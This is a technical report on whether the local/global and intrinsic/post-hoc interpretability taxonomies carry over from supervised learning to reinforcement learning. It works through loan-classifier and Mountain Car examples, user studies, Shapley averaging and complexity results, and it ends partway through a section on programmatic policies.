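# Do interpretability taxonomies for reinforcement learning apply to machine learning in general?

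## The two distinctions and how they reached reinforcement learning

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Some XAI methods highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier, some replace a neural network with a small decision tree, and some produce a sentence of English. Surveys often sort these methods using two distinctions, scope and timing. Scope separates local explanations, which cover a single output of a model, from global explanations, which cover the model's behaviour as a whole. Timing separates intrinsically interpretable models, which are readable because their builders gave them a restricted form, from post-hoc explanations, which come from analysing a model after training.

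Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the branch of XAI for agents that learn from rewards, and its surveys use both distinctions. Researchers who worked mostly on supervised models first drew these distinctions, and XRL later adopted them.

### A loan classifier and a car in a valley

Supervised learning means training a model to predict given labels from a fixed set of examples. Take a bank with records of past loans. Each record pairs a vector $x$ (income, debt ratio, number of late payments) with a label $y$, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Training looks for the function $f$ with the smallest total error on those records,

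$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for each bad prediction. For a new applicant the bank computes $f(x)$ and lends if the number clears a cut-off. The records stay the same whatever $f$ turns out to be.

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by reward to choose actions in an environment that its actions change. Nobody supplies the right answers. A standard toy problem is Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The state $s$ is the pair of position $p$ and velocity $v$. There are three actions: push left (−1), don't push (0) and push right (+1). The reward is −1 for every time step until the car gets to the flag, so faster is better. The transition rule, which fixes the next state, is in the usual version

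$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,a_t - 0.0025\cos(3p_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + v_{t+1}.$$

The engine contributes at most 0.001 per step and gravity up to 0.0025, so the car can't drive straight up to the flag. It has to back up the left-hand hill first and use the momentum from rolling down. The task is a good test case for explanations because the correct action sometimes looks like a mistake.

In other problems the transition may be random, and then a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ takes the place of the fixed rule. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. The agent's policy, $\pi(s)$, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Running the policy produces a trajectory, one sequence of states, actions and rewards:

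$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_1, s_1, a_1, r_2, \dots).$$

The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a Mountain Car run that takes 120 steps has a return of −120. Last comes the action-value function,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big],$$

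the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Many agents estimate $Q$ and pick the action with the highest value. A deep Q-network is a neural network that does the estimating.

In practice the two settings are closer than the formulas suggest. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that people who want credit can improve their debt ratio by asking for larger credit lines while spending as before, so a credit model in use affects the applicants it will later assess. The training procedure doesn't account for this effect, whereas an RL agent learns from the states its own actions led to.

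### The four labels

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which Puiutta and Veith (2020) believed to be the first overview of XRL, defines both distinctions. An explanation is global if it covers the model's general behaviour and local if it covers a specific decision. A local explanation may also concern "a group of instances", so its scope can extend well beyond one decision. The second distinction depends on when someone extracts the information. An intrinsic model is self-explanatory from training onwards because its builders limited its complexity. Post-hoc interpretability comes from analysing the model after training, by creating a second, simpler model that explains the first.

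The rest of this report uses five technical terms. A decision tree is a model that reaches its output through a series of tests on the input, such as "debt ratio above 0.4?", with a branch for each answer. A surrogate model is a simpler model that people can read, trained to imitate another model. A saliency map shows how much each part of an input affected one output. A method is model-agnostic if it works on any model, usually because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific if it depends on a particular type of model.

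Puiutta and Veith give surrogates and saliency maps as examples of post-hoc methods, but saliency maps don't fit their definition. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of an output with respect to the input, which can be computed without building a second model. The wider reading, which counts any analysis of an already trained model as post-hoc, covers both examples and is safer to use.

| Label | Loan classifier $f(x)$ | Mountain Car policy $\pi(s)$ |
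|---|---|---|
| Local | Why this applicant's score fell below the cut-off | Why the car pushes left at position −0.7 and velocity −0.02 |
| Global | How income, debt ratio and late payments affect scores across all applicants | Which way the car pushes at every position and velocity |
| Intrinsic | A three-question decision tree that the bank trained directly on its records | A policy that consists of one rule: push in the direction of travel |
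| Post-hoc | A saliency map for a neural network that the bank had already trained | A decision tree that imitates an already trained Q-network |

Each method gets one label from each axis. The bank's three-question tree is intrinsic. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path one applicant takes through it is a local explanation of that applicant's result. The one-rule policy, which gets the car to the flag, is labeled the same way.

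Puiutta and Veith describe a post-hoc, global example on Mountain Car, in which Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate tree to reproduce the Q-values of a deep RL agent, with a small linear model at each leaf. One leaf covers a range of positions and velocities in which the car is rolling leftwards up the hill. The average Q-value there is highest for pushing left, which prepares the final rush to the right. A reader can look up this rule to understand why the agent pushes backward. The tree also gives velocity an influence score of 376.86 and position a score of 171.28, so velocity weighs a little over twice as much in the agent's estimates. Neither the rule nor the scores establish whether the tree matches the agent closely enough to be trusted.

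The model-agnostic label often appears alongside the other four. Puiutta and Veith write that intrinsic models are model-specific and post-hoc methods usually model-agnostic. But *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a study of how stable global interpretations are, includes a table of fourteen common methods. Eight are post-hoc, and five of those are marked as model-specific, including saliency maps. A post-hoc method therefore won't necessarily run on every model.

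### From classifiers to agents

Puiutta and Veith took their scheme from earlier work on XAI and don't claim to have designed it for RL. Their survey presents it under the heading "XAI Taxonomy". They adapted its diagram from *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), a survey of XAI by Adadi and Berrada. The accompanying illustration, which shows a deep neural network with an input and an output, comes from *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), by Du, Liu and Hu. Puiutta and Veith used the scheme to sort a new collection of methods that people had used on RL. In their discussion, they say they collected these methods because most XAI methods are tailored to supervised learning.

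The two sources for those boxes had little to do with agents. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, by Adadi and Berrada, draws on 381 papers, found with search terms that included "classifier" and "decision tree". It mentions an RL system, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, as a reason for wanting explanations, because people might learn its strategies. Du and colleagues cover linear models, tree ensembles, image-recognition networks and the recurrent networks then common in translation and image captioning. Their example of a friendly explanation is about a refused mortgage. Some of these models aren't classifiers, since a translation model outputs sentences, but for nearly every model they discuss, the training data contained the outputs the model was supposed to produce.

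Lipton's earlier essay, from 2016, separates transparency from post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works. Lipton considers it at three levels: whether a person could step through the entire model in reasonable time (simulatability), whether each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), and whether anyone understands the training algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that it converges (algorithmic transparency). Post-hoc interpretability concerns what else we can learn from the model, and may leave its mechanism unexplained. Lipton lists natural language explanations, visualisations of what a model has learned, and explanations by example among the common approaches. The same three appear in Adadi and Berrada's account of explaining a black box from outside, so their account fairly clearly descends from Lipton's.

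Lipton's essay deals mainly with supervised learning, and Lipton thought that covering other paradigms, including RL, would be "counterproductive" to clarifying the concept. In the discussion, Lipton lists an extension to RL as future work and speculates that reinforcement learners might meet some of the purposes of interpretability, because they directly model the interaction between a system and its surroundings and can learn what their actions cause. Puiutta and Veith sort RL methods into the categories without taking up that work or asking whether the categories mean something different for an agent.

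The scheme had already drawn on RL before 2020, since two of Lipton's own examples of post-hoc methods come from RL. In one, Krening and colleagues used text from human players to train a second model that turns an agent's state into a verbal account of its strategy. Lipton warns that such an account may be plausible and still misdescribe what the agent does. The other is a saliency map that Wang and colleagues made for a deep Q-network. Lipton's general recipe for a saliency map takes the gradient of the output for the correct class. Unlike a loan record, a state in Mountain Car has no correct class, because nobody has labelled it with the right push. Wang and colleagues instead mapped two other quantities, the network's estimate of how good the state is and its estimate of each action's advantage over the others. "Local, post-hoc" describes both kinds of map correctly, but whoever makes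 the map for an agent must choose which output to explain, and a different choice would give a different map.

Between Lipton and Puiutta and Veith the scheme also changed, in two ways that matter to anyone who has to apply it.

The first change is from asking whether a person can follow the model, as Lipton does, to asking when interpretability is obtained, as Du and colleagues do, followed by Puiutta and Veith. The two tests can give different results. Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Du and colleagues class all three as intrinsically interpretable, along with attention models (networks that assign weights to the parts of their input). A Mountain Car policy in the form of a tree with ten thousand leaves would therefore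 be intrinsically interpretable under Du and colleagues' classification but opaque by Lipton's standard. Puiutta and Veith do mention restricted complexity, which ought to exclude such a tree, but they don't specify a limit.

The second change is that scope, which began as a subdivision of timing, became a separate distinction. For Lipton, local explanations are one kind of post-hoc interpretation. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a proposal for judging explanations of individual predictions, places global interpretability under Lipton's transparency and local interpretability under his post-hoc heading. Du and colleagues separated scope from timing by discussing global and local forms of both intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. Puiutta and Veith fully crossed the two distinctions in a four-cell table, although one cell is nearly empty.

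Some researchers now treat the independence of the axes as settled. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which applies the scheme to models that analyze tissue slides, calls its dimensions orthogonal but adds that most methods in the field are post-hoc and local. The fourteen methods in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* show a similar pattern. All six intrinsic methods are global, and seven of the eight post-hoc methods are local. The exception is permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when someone shuffles a feature's values. The axes are logically independent, but a person who knew only the timing labels in that list could guess the scope label correctly for thirteen of the fourteen methods, which probably explains why people so often confuse the two.

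Du and colleagues also claim that intrinsic models give undistorted explanations but may predict less well, while post-hoc methods keep the original model's accuracy but only approximate how it reaches its predictions. Puiutta and Veith repeat this claim for RL. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions in both settings. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) points to a two-layer additive model, built for a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, that performed about as well as black boxes. In RL, Puiutta and Veith describe a system by Verma and colleagues that writes a racing policy as a short readable program. The program drove slower laps than the neural network, but it steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks it hadn't seen in training. While a bank comparing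 classifiers on accuracy has a single number to weigh against readability, whether the racing program performs worse than the network depends on which part of its driving one measures.

### The labels today

XRL researchers still use the scheme. *TREX* (2026), a method for explaining agents that balance several objectives, describes intrinsic versus post-hoc and global versus local as a commonly used taxonomy in the field. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses "global" for explanations of an agent's policy and describes that work as less mature. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026), on predicting student performance, defines interpretability much as Puiutta and Veith do, as the ability to generate explanations and present them so that people can predict what the model will do.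 Its definition of "intrinsic" is looser than theirs because it includes any model with a part that generates explanations, even if the rest of the model is complicated.

Other recent XRL work has changed these distinctions or dropped them. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) divides methods by timing into three groups: policies that are readable by design, methods that build an explanation component into the RL algorithm and deliver insights during training, and analyses of a finished black box. Its example of a readable policy is a table of Q-values, where a user can look up a state and see which action scores highest. For Mountain Car, someone would first have to divide position and velocity into bins, and the table would stay readable only if the bins were few. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* keeps two categories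 but calls the intrinsic property "interpretability" and the post-hoc operation "explainability". Puiutta and Veith use "interpretability" for both, so a reader can't tell from the word alone which one an author means. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the distinctions with a new classification based on what an explanation is about and how it's produced.

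The same labels are just as common outside RL. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts methods for language models by both axes and finds that most are post-hoc, with an emphasis on local explanations because a single prediction is easier to inspect. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) presents the axes for machine learning in general, but notes that researchers don't fully agree on the categories and have paid very little attention to unsupervised learning, in which a model finds structure in unlabeled data, so even the general scheme has mostly been applied to supervised models.

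The two distinctions came to RL from machine learning in general, so they do apply beyond it. Two harder questions remain. The first is whether the borrowed labels keep their meaning in RL, where a single action, such as a push to the left, makes sense only as part of a run of perhaps 120 steps, while a single loan decision can be understood on its own. The second is whether the categories that XRL researchers later built around rewards, transitions and trajectories are useful for a model that has none of the three.

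## Deciding whether an explanation is local or global

Labelling an explanation by scope involves identifying what it explains, then which inputs it has to hold for, and then whether it depends on anything that happens after the output in question. For a classifier, the first two steps usually settle the label, and the third rarely matters. For an agent, even identifying what is being explained can take some thought, and two explanations with the same label can differ a lot in how much future behaviour they assume.

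### Actions, trajectories and policies

A loan classifier offers two targets: its output $f(x)$ for one applicant $x$ (local), or $f$ across a distribution of inputs, meaning the applicants the bank expects to see (global). Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, give an exact version of the difference for one type of explanation, the sufficient reason. This is a set $S$ of features that settles the prediction: as long as those features keep their values, changing the others makes no difference. For one applicant $x$ the condition is

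$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is a record that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from some other record $z$. In the global version the same equation has to hold for every $x$ as well as every $z$. So for a classifier, the test is whether the explanation keeps $x$ fixed or has to work for all of them.

A policy is also a function, so the same test partly works on $\pi(s)$. Suppose the car in Mountain Car swings up the left-hand hill twice before it reaches the flag. Somebody might want an explanation of one action (why the car pushed left at a particular step), of the trajectory (why this run needed two swings) or of the policy (how the car drives in general). The loan classifier has no equivalent of the trajectory, because one applicant's record doesn't lead to the next.

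That leaves two labels for three targets, and researchers label the trajectory differently. Puiutta and Veith let a local explanation cover a group of instances, which would make an explanation of one run local. But Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, count strategy summaries as global, even though they are only short clips of an agent's play, because the clips are meant to convey the whole policy. Both readings are defensible. It's safer to write the target next to the label ("local, one action" or "global, policy, from five clips"), much as Saulières classifies explanations by what they are about.

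### Reasons that lie in the future

A bank can explain why it turned down an applicant by pointing to something in the applicant's record, such as a debt ratio that was too high. Repayment lies in the future, but the calculation of $f(x)$ uses nothing from the future. In contrast, the car's position and velocity don't explain much about why it pushed left. It is more useful to explain that the car will gain speed for the climb.

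An agent that picks the action with the highest $Q^\pi(s,a)$ compares expected returns, which depend on what the policy does in other states. Imagine a second policy that pushes left everywhere. At position −0.7 and velocity −0.02, both cars push left. But the second car never reaches the flag, so "to build up speed for the climb" explains the first car's push and not the second's. The explanation has a local target, but whether it is true depends on the rest of the policy.

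In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built explanations of this kind for an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about constructing bases and armies. They simplified the game to four actions and nine state variables. A person first draws a graph of which variables influence which others, and labels each arrow with the action that produces the influence. While the agent trains, the method fits an equation to each arrow. To answer "why did the agent build supply depots?", it follows the chain of arrows from that action to the variables that bring reward, which are the numbers of units and buildings destroyed. If the chain is long, the explanation includes only its two ends.

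To answer a "why not" question, the method works out a second chain for the action the agent didn't take and reports only the differences between the two chains. In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The agent has one supply depot, and according to the model, barracks would be the better choice at three. The method therefore answers that more depots are more desirable at this point, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

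The explanation is local because the user asked about one action at one moment, but its content extends well past that moment. The arrow leading on from supply depots applies only when the agent takes a further action, so the chain from depots to destroyed buildings assumes that the agent will later take it. The label "local" alone doesn't convey that assumption.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, split evenly into four groups. Participants watched clips of the agent, read explanations, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so always answering "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. The average score was 10.90 with causal explanations, 10.20 with a more detailed version of the graph, 8.97 with explanations that only named relevant variables, and 8.53 with no explanations.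 Scores with causal explanations were significantly higher than with no explanations ($p = 0.006$) or relevant-variable explanations ($p = 0.034$), while scores with the detailed version weren't significantly higher than either. Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between groups.

The gain is modest, but half of the test clips showed behaviour that participants could work out only by combining chains from different training clips. Participants did slightly worse on those clips than on the familiar ones. If the gain holds for both kinds of clip, some participants formed a more general understanding of the agent from explanations of single actions.

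The causal models were more accurate in some settings than in others. When Madumal and colleagues used them to predict the agent's next action by computer, simple linear equations gave an accuracy of 94.7% in StarCraft but 69.7% in Mountain Car, which has only three actions. The method also needs somebody to supply the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes that requirement by learning the graph from data, though a person still has to specify the variables.

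### Scope as a setting

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, get at the future by simulating it. Their example is a small grid on which an agent has to reach the far corner while avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why the agent moves up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the user's alternative into a policy of its own. It adds a bonus $Q_I$ for the actions the user proposed to the agent's learned values $Q_t$:

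$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a).$$

It then simulates both policies for $n$ steps, translates the states along each path into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and reports what happens on one path but not the other.

The bonus fades with distance from the current state. The method multiplies it by a weight

$$w(s_i, s_t) = e^{-\left(d(s_i, s_t)/\sigma\right)^2},$$

where $d$ measures how far a simulated state $s_i$ is from the current state $s_t$. With a small $\sigma$ the alternative policy departs from the agent's own for a step or so, and the explanation is in effect about one action. With a large $\sigma$ the two policies differ over a long stretch, and the explanation is about a run of actions or the policy as a whole. Van der Waa and colleagues say outright that the thing to be explained can be one action, several in a row, or the entire policy. A survey that lists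 this method as local is right for some values of $\sigma$, and so is a survey that lists it as global.

In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations about the agent's strategy over explanations of a single action. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best single move on such a simple grid was mostly obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. The survey also asked which explanations people thought helped them but didn't test whether they understood the agent any better. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) later tested the contrastive format more rigorously in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, comparing global explanations that describe a policy in full with ones that describe how it differs from a policy the reader already knows. The full descriptions were generally more effective when they were no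 longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer.

### Explaining stretches of behaviour

*TREX*, the method for agents with several objectives, explains an agent through stretches of its behaviour. One of its test cases is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-limbed robot that has to balance speed against saving energy according to weights the user sets. For a given setting, TREX records 25 runs of up to 500 steps, cuts them into overlapping 20-step segments, and groups similar segments with a clustering algorithm. It then trains a small policy to imitate the agent from all the segments, and another for each cluster with that cluster left out. The behaviour in a cluster counts as important if leaving it out changes the results.

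With equal weights, the policy trained on everything had a return of 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for saving energy. Without the first cluster, speed went up to 2,387 and energy saving fell to 1,813. Without the third, speed fell to 1,273 and energy saving rose to 2,360. Video of the segments fits these numbers, since the first cluster consists of short, slow hops and the third of longer, faster strides. (The paper's discussion section has the effect of the first cluster the wrong way round.)

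The explanation covers a type of movement that recurs across many runs, so its scope is wider than one trajectory but narrower than a whole policy. It also holds for only one weighting of speed and energy. When speed has three quarters of the weight, removing any one of six clusters changes the speed return by less than 2% and the energy return by less than 5%. The best label is probably "global, for this preference". Even then, the explanation directly describes the imitating policy, whose speed return at equal weights is about 10% below the agent's.

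TREX grew out of data attribution for supervised models, which traces an output back to the training examples responsible for it. The retraining step came from that work and carries over easily to classifiers. A bank, for example, could cluster its loan records, then leave out one cluster at a time and retrain. Only the 20-step segment is specific to agents, because the steps in a run, unlike loan records, have an order.

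### Groups and averages in supervised learning

Even so, the boundary is not sharp for classifiers. Suppose someone asks why a bank's model refuses so many self-employed applicants. The question is about a group, not one applicant or all of them. Under Puiutta and Veith's definition, the answer would be local. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes global explanations as covering a wider region of the input space, and relates one type to methods that look for changes that would flip the predictions for a whole group. Under that usage, the same answer would be closer to global.

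Decision trees make the distinction unclear for another reason. In the bank's three-question tree, the path that explains one applicant's result also explains the result of everyone else who reaches the same leaf. The explanation is the same whether the leaf holds three people or thirty thousand.

In the third blurred case, which is the most common and the easiest to get wrong, people build a global explanation by averaging local attributions over every input. A local attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. Suppose a bank scores applicants on whether their job is permanent or temporary and whether they want a long or a short loan, and lends to anyone with 50 points or more. All four combinations are equally common.

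| Job | Loan term | Score | Score with the other term | Effect of choosing the long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Long | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Permanent | Short | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Temporary | Long | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Temporary | Short | 60 | 40 | −20 |

Every applicant in the table would get the opposite decision by switching to the other loan term, but the average effect of the long term is $(20 + 20 - 20 - 20)/4 = 0$. If the bank relied on that average, it would wrongly conclude that the loan term doesn't matter.

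Shapley values, a popular form of attribution, have the same problem more generally. A feature's Shapley value for an input $x$ averages the change in $v(S)$ when the feature joins a set $S$ of other features. In one widely used variant, $v(S)$ is the mean prediction among records that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. For the four applicants in the table, the loan term gets +5, −5, −5 and +5, which again average to zero. Averaging this $v(S)$ over all inputs gives the overall mean prediction, whatever $S$ is, so the changes cancel and the Shapley values of every feature in every model average to exactly zero.

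The usual fix is to drop the minus signs before averaging. For the effects in the table, that gives 20, which shows that the term matters but not in which direction. Averaging separately by type of job gives +20 for permanent and −20 for temporary. This is the most informative of the three approaches, and it is an explanation of subgroups.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) treats global scope as aggregating local values over the data distribution, which is reasonable for labelling. An averaged attribution is global in what it describes, but a reader needs to know how the values were combined and over which inputs. For an agent, the inputs are states, and which states come up depends on the policy. This dependence also makes it difficult to test a global surrogate.

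### Which is harder to compute

In a 2024 paper, Bassan and colleagues tested the intuition that explaining a whole model is harder than explaining one of its outputs. They used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the necessary computing time grows with their size. They compared linear classifiers, decision trees (strictly, a slightly more general kind of diagram) and neural networks on several tasks, each in a local and a global version. The tasks included finding the smallest sufficient reason, deciding whether a feature is redundant (it never affects whether a set of features is sufficient), and deciding whether a feature is necessary (every sufficient reason includes it).

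| Model | Smallest sufficient reason | Redundant feature | Necessary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Global harder | Equally hard | Both easy |
| Decision tree | Local harder | Local harder | Both easy |
| Neural network | Local harder | Local harder | Global harder |

"Easy" here means that an algorithm can solve the task in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The comparisons assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. A fourth task, counting the ways to fill in the remaining features without changing the prediction, is equally hard in both versions for all three models.

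A global sufficient reason can be easier to find than a local one. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has late payments or a high debt ratio. For an applicant with both, either one alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal, so there are two minimal explanations for the same person. With more features the number can grow exponentially, so a search for the smallest explanation may have to check a huge number of candidates. A global sufficient reason has to work for every applicant, and only the set of both features does. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one minimal global set. An algorithm can therefore find it by starting from all the features and discarding each one if the rest still suffice, in any order.

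Each of those checks is fast for a decision tree, so the whole global task is fast. The path an applicant takes through the tree immediately gives a sufficient reason, but not necessarily the smallest one, and finding the smallest is NP-complete even for a tree. For linear classifiers, the local task is easier than the global one. Multiplying each feature's weight by its value gives its exact contribution to one prediction, so the smallest local set is easy to find. A global check has to consider every possible input at once, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

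The global version is partly easier because it demands so little judgement: it lists every feature that ever matters to anyone. In a realistic model that may well be all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, the 2026 follow-up, makes this criticism and relaxes the requirement. Instead of holding for every input, a global explanation now has to preserve the prediction with high enough probability on average:

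$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\Pr_{z}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

In the earlier example, a bank refuses people who have late payments or high debt. Assuming all four kinds of applicant are equally common, consider one who is refused with high debt but no late payments. A second applicant, about whom we know nothing, has a 3/4 chance of the same result. If we learn that he has no late payments either, the chance drops to 1/2, and if we also learn that his debt is high, it rises to 1. So adding a feature to the explanation of a single prediction can make it worse. Averaged over all four kinds of applicant, the chance of the same result is 0.625 with no features known, 0.75 with one and 1 with both. The paper proves that, for any model, adding a feature never lowers this average.

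This guarantees that discarding features one at a time gives a minimal result. If the average is taken over a fixed dataset, the procedure takes polynomial time for any model whose predictions take polynomial time, including neural networks. The corresponding local task is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. The same difference between the local and global tasks holds for decision trees when the features are statistically independent.

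The bank example shows the drawback of relaxing the definition. With a threshold of $\delta = 0.75$, "late payments" on its own qualifies as a global explanation, even though it is perfect for the half of applicants who have late payments and no better than chance for the rest. Averaging obscures this difference, much as it obscured the effect of the loan term.

Two papers from 2025 suggest that scope is only one of several things that affect the difficulty. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature. If those functions are smooth curves, checking globally whether a feature is redundant is easy for continuous inputs and coNP-complete for discrete ones. The paper on Shapley values shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, both local and global Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for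 several kinds of model, including decision trees and linear regression.

A policy that picks one of three pushes is formally a classifier of states, so these theorems apply to it unchanged. They cover questions like "which features of this state determine the action?" but not explanations based on the action's consequences, because those also require the transition rule and the policy's later choices.

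### What people get from each kind

Huber and colleagues tested whether people understand an agent better from global information, local information or a combination. They trained three agents to play Pac-Man with different reward functions, one of which rewarded only eating power pills. Each of the 133 participants saw video summaries of all three agents, made up of five moments of play with a little context around each. For half of the participants, an algorithm picked moments in which the choice of action made a big difference to the expected return. The other half saw moments sampled at random from the agent's play. Within each half, some participants also saw a saliency map over the video, which made four groups of 33 or 34 people.

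In Huber and colleagues' study, no group saw saliency maps without a summary. They explain that a saliency map always belongs to a particular state, so choosing which states to show is already a global decision. The study therefore measures what maps add to a summary, not how well local explanations work on their own.

The choice of moments made a clear difference. In one task, participants had to name the objects that mattered most to each agent. Without saliency maps, those who saw important moments scored 2.5 on average, against 1.5 for those who saw random ones ($p = 0.008$). With saliency maps, the scores were 2.55 and 0.73 ($p < 0.001$). The effect sizes were 0.34 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 means no difference between groups and 1 means complete separation. In a second task, participants judged which of two agents played better. Those who saw important moments got 2.1 out of 3 comparisons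 right on average, against 1.63 for those who saw random ones ($p = 0.014$, effect size 0.30). The difference was not significant among participants with saliency maps. Saliency maps didn't significantly improve the scores in either task.

Local explanations of an agent can be more useful than global ones. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two studies with the same four-group layout, one on a simulated motorway and one on Pac-Man. They replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, a local explanation that shows how much of each kind of reward the agent expects from an action. Participants had to work out the agents' priorities, and this time the local explanation helped more than the summary did. Summaries of important moments did help in Pac-Man, and the combination helped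 further when two agents differed only slightly.

Saliency maps and reward decomposition are both local, so scope can't explain why reward decomposition helped participants much more than saliency maps did. One possible reason is that reward decomposition depends on later steps. It shows what the agent expects to gain in future, while a saliency map only shows which parts of the current screen affected the choice. The task may also have favored reward decomposition, because participants had to rank the agents' priorities and the bars showed the size of each reward component, which is close to showing the answer. The presentation also differed, since groups with the bars saw still images and groups without them saw short videos.

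In a 2020 study, Alqaraawi and colleagues gave people saliency maps for an image classifier and asked them to predict its decisions. According to Huber and colleagues, people with maps did better than people without them, but were still right only about 60% of the time. Huber and colleagues also mention two studies that asked people to predict the actions of RL agents, which found no clear advantage for saliency maps.

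*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2022), a shorter version of the Pac-Man study, offers an explanation. To use a saliency map for an image classifier, a person only has to recognise the object that led to the label. With an agent, they also have to work out how the highlighted area affects what the agent does in the long run. Saliency maps are also harder to follow in a moving video. One participant couldn't say whether an agent should look around the whole board or concentrate on a small area.

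This account fits the argument that "local" covers more in RL than for classifiers, but it relies on participants' comments and on comparing separate experiments. The classifier study and the agent studies used different people, pictures and maps, so a small positive result in one and a null result in another are not evidence of a difference between classifiers and agents. A proper test of transfer would use the same screens and the same kind of map for both. Half of the participants would predict whether a classifier reports a blue ghost on a Pac-Man screen, and the other half would predict which way an agent moves next.

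## Deciding whether an explanation is intrinsic or post-hoc

People use three criteria to decide whether a model was readable when training ended (intrinsic) or was explained later (post-hoc). The criteria are whether the builders restricted the model's form before training, whether the explanation comes from analysing an already trained model, and whether the readable object is the one that makes the decisions. By all three, the bank's three-question tree is intrinsic and a saliency map is post-hoc. People disagree about methods for which the criteria conflict.

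| Case | Form of the deciding model restricted in advance? | Explanation derived from a trained model? | Readable object makes the decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-question tree trained on loan records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saliency map for a network | No | Yes | No |
| Tree that describes a Q-network still in use | No | Yes | No |
| Program extracted from a network, which then replaces it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
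| Network with a layer of named concepts | In part | No | In part |
| Attention weights in a text classifier | In part | No | Disputed |
| Tree of 7,000 nodes trained on loan records | Yes | No | It decides, but hardly anyone could read it |

### A program that takes over from a network

The racing program described earlier is the clearest conflict in the table. It comes from *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a method of the same name (PIRL) and tested it mainly on a car-racing simulator called TORCS. The agent receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering.

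PIRL starts with ordinary deep RL, in which a neural network learns to drive. Separately, a person writes a sketch, a grammar that defines which programs the search may consider. For TORCS, the sketch allowed if-then-else rules that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in control engineering. A PID controller computes an action from the gap between a sensor reading $x$ and a target $\epsilon$:

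$$a_t = c_1(\epsilon - x_t) + c_2\sum_{k=0}^{4}(\epsilon - x_{t-k}) + c_3(x_{t-1} - x_t).$$

The action depends on the current gap, the sum of the gaps over the last five readings, and the latest change in the reading. The sketch fixes this form, and the search sets the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ and the conditions for switching.

Next, the network drives a lap while the method records the sensor readings and the network's responses. The search then looks for a program $e$ whose outputs are as close as possible to those of the network $e_N$ on the recorded histories $h$:

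$$\min_{e} \sum_{h} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert.$$

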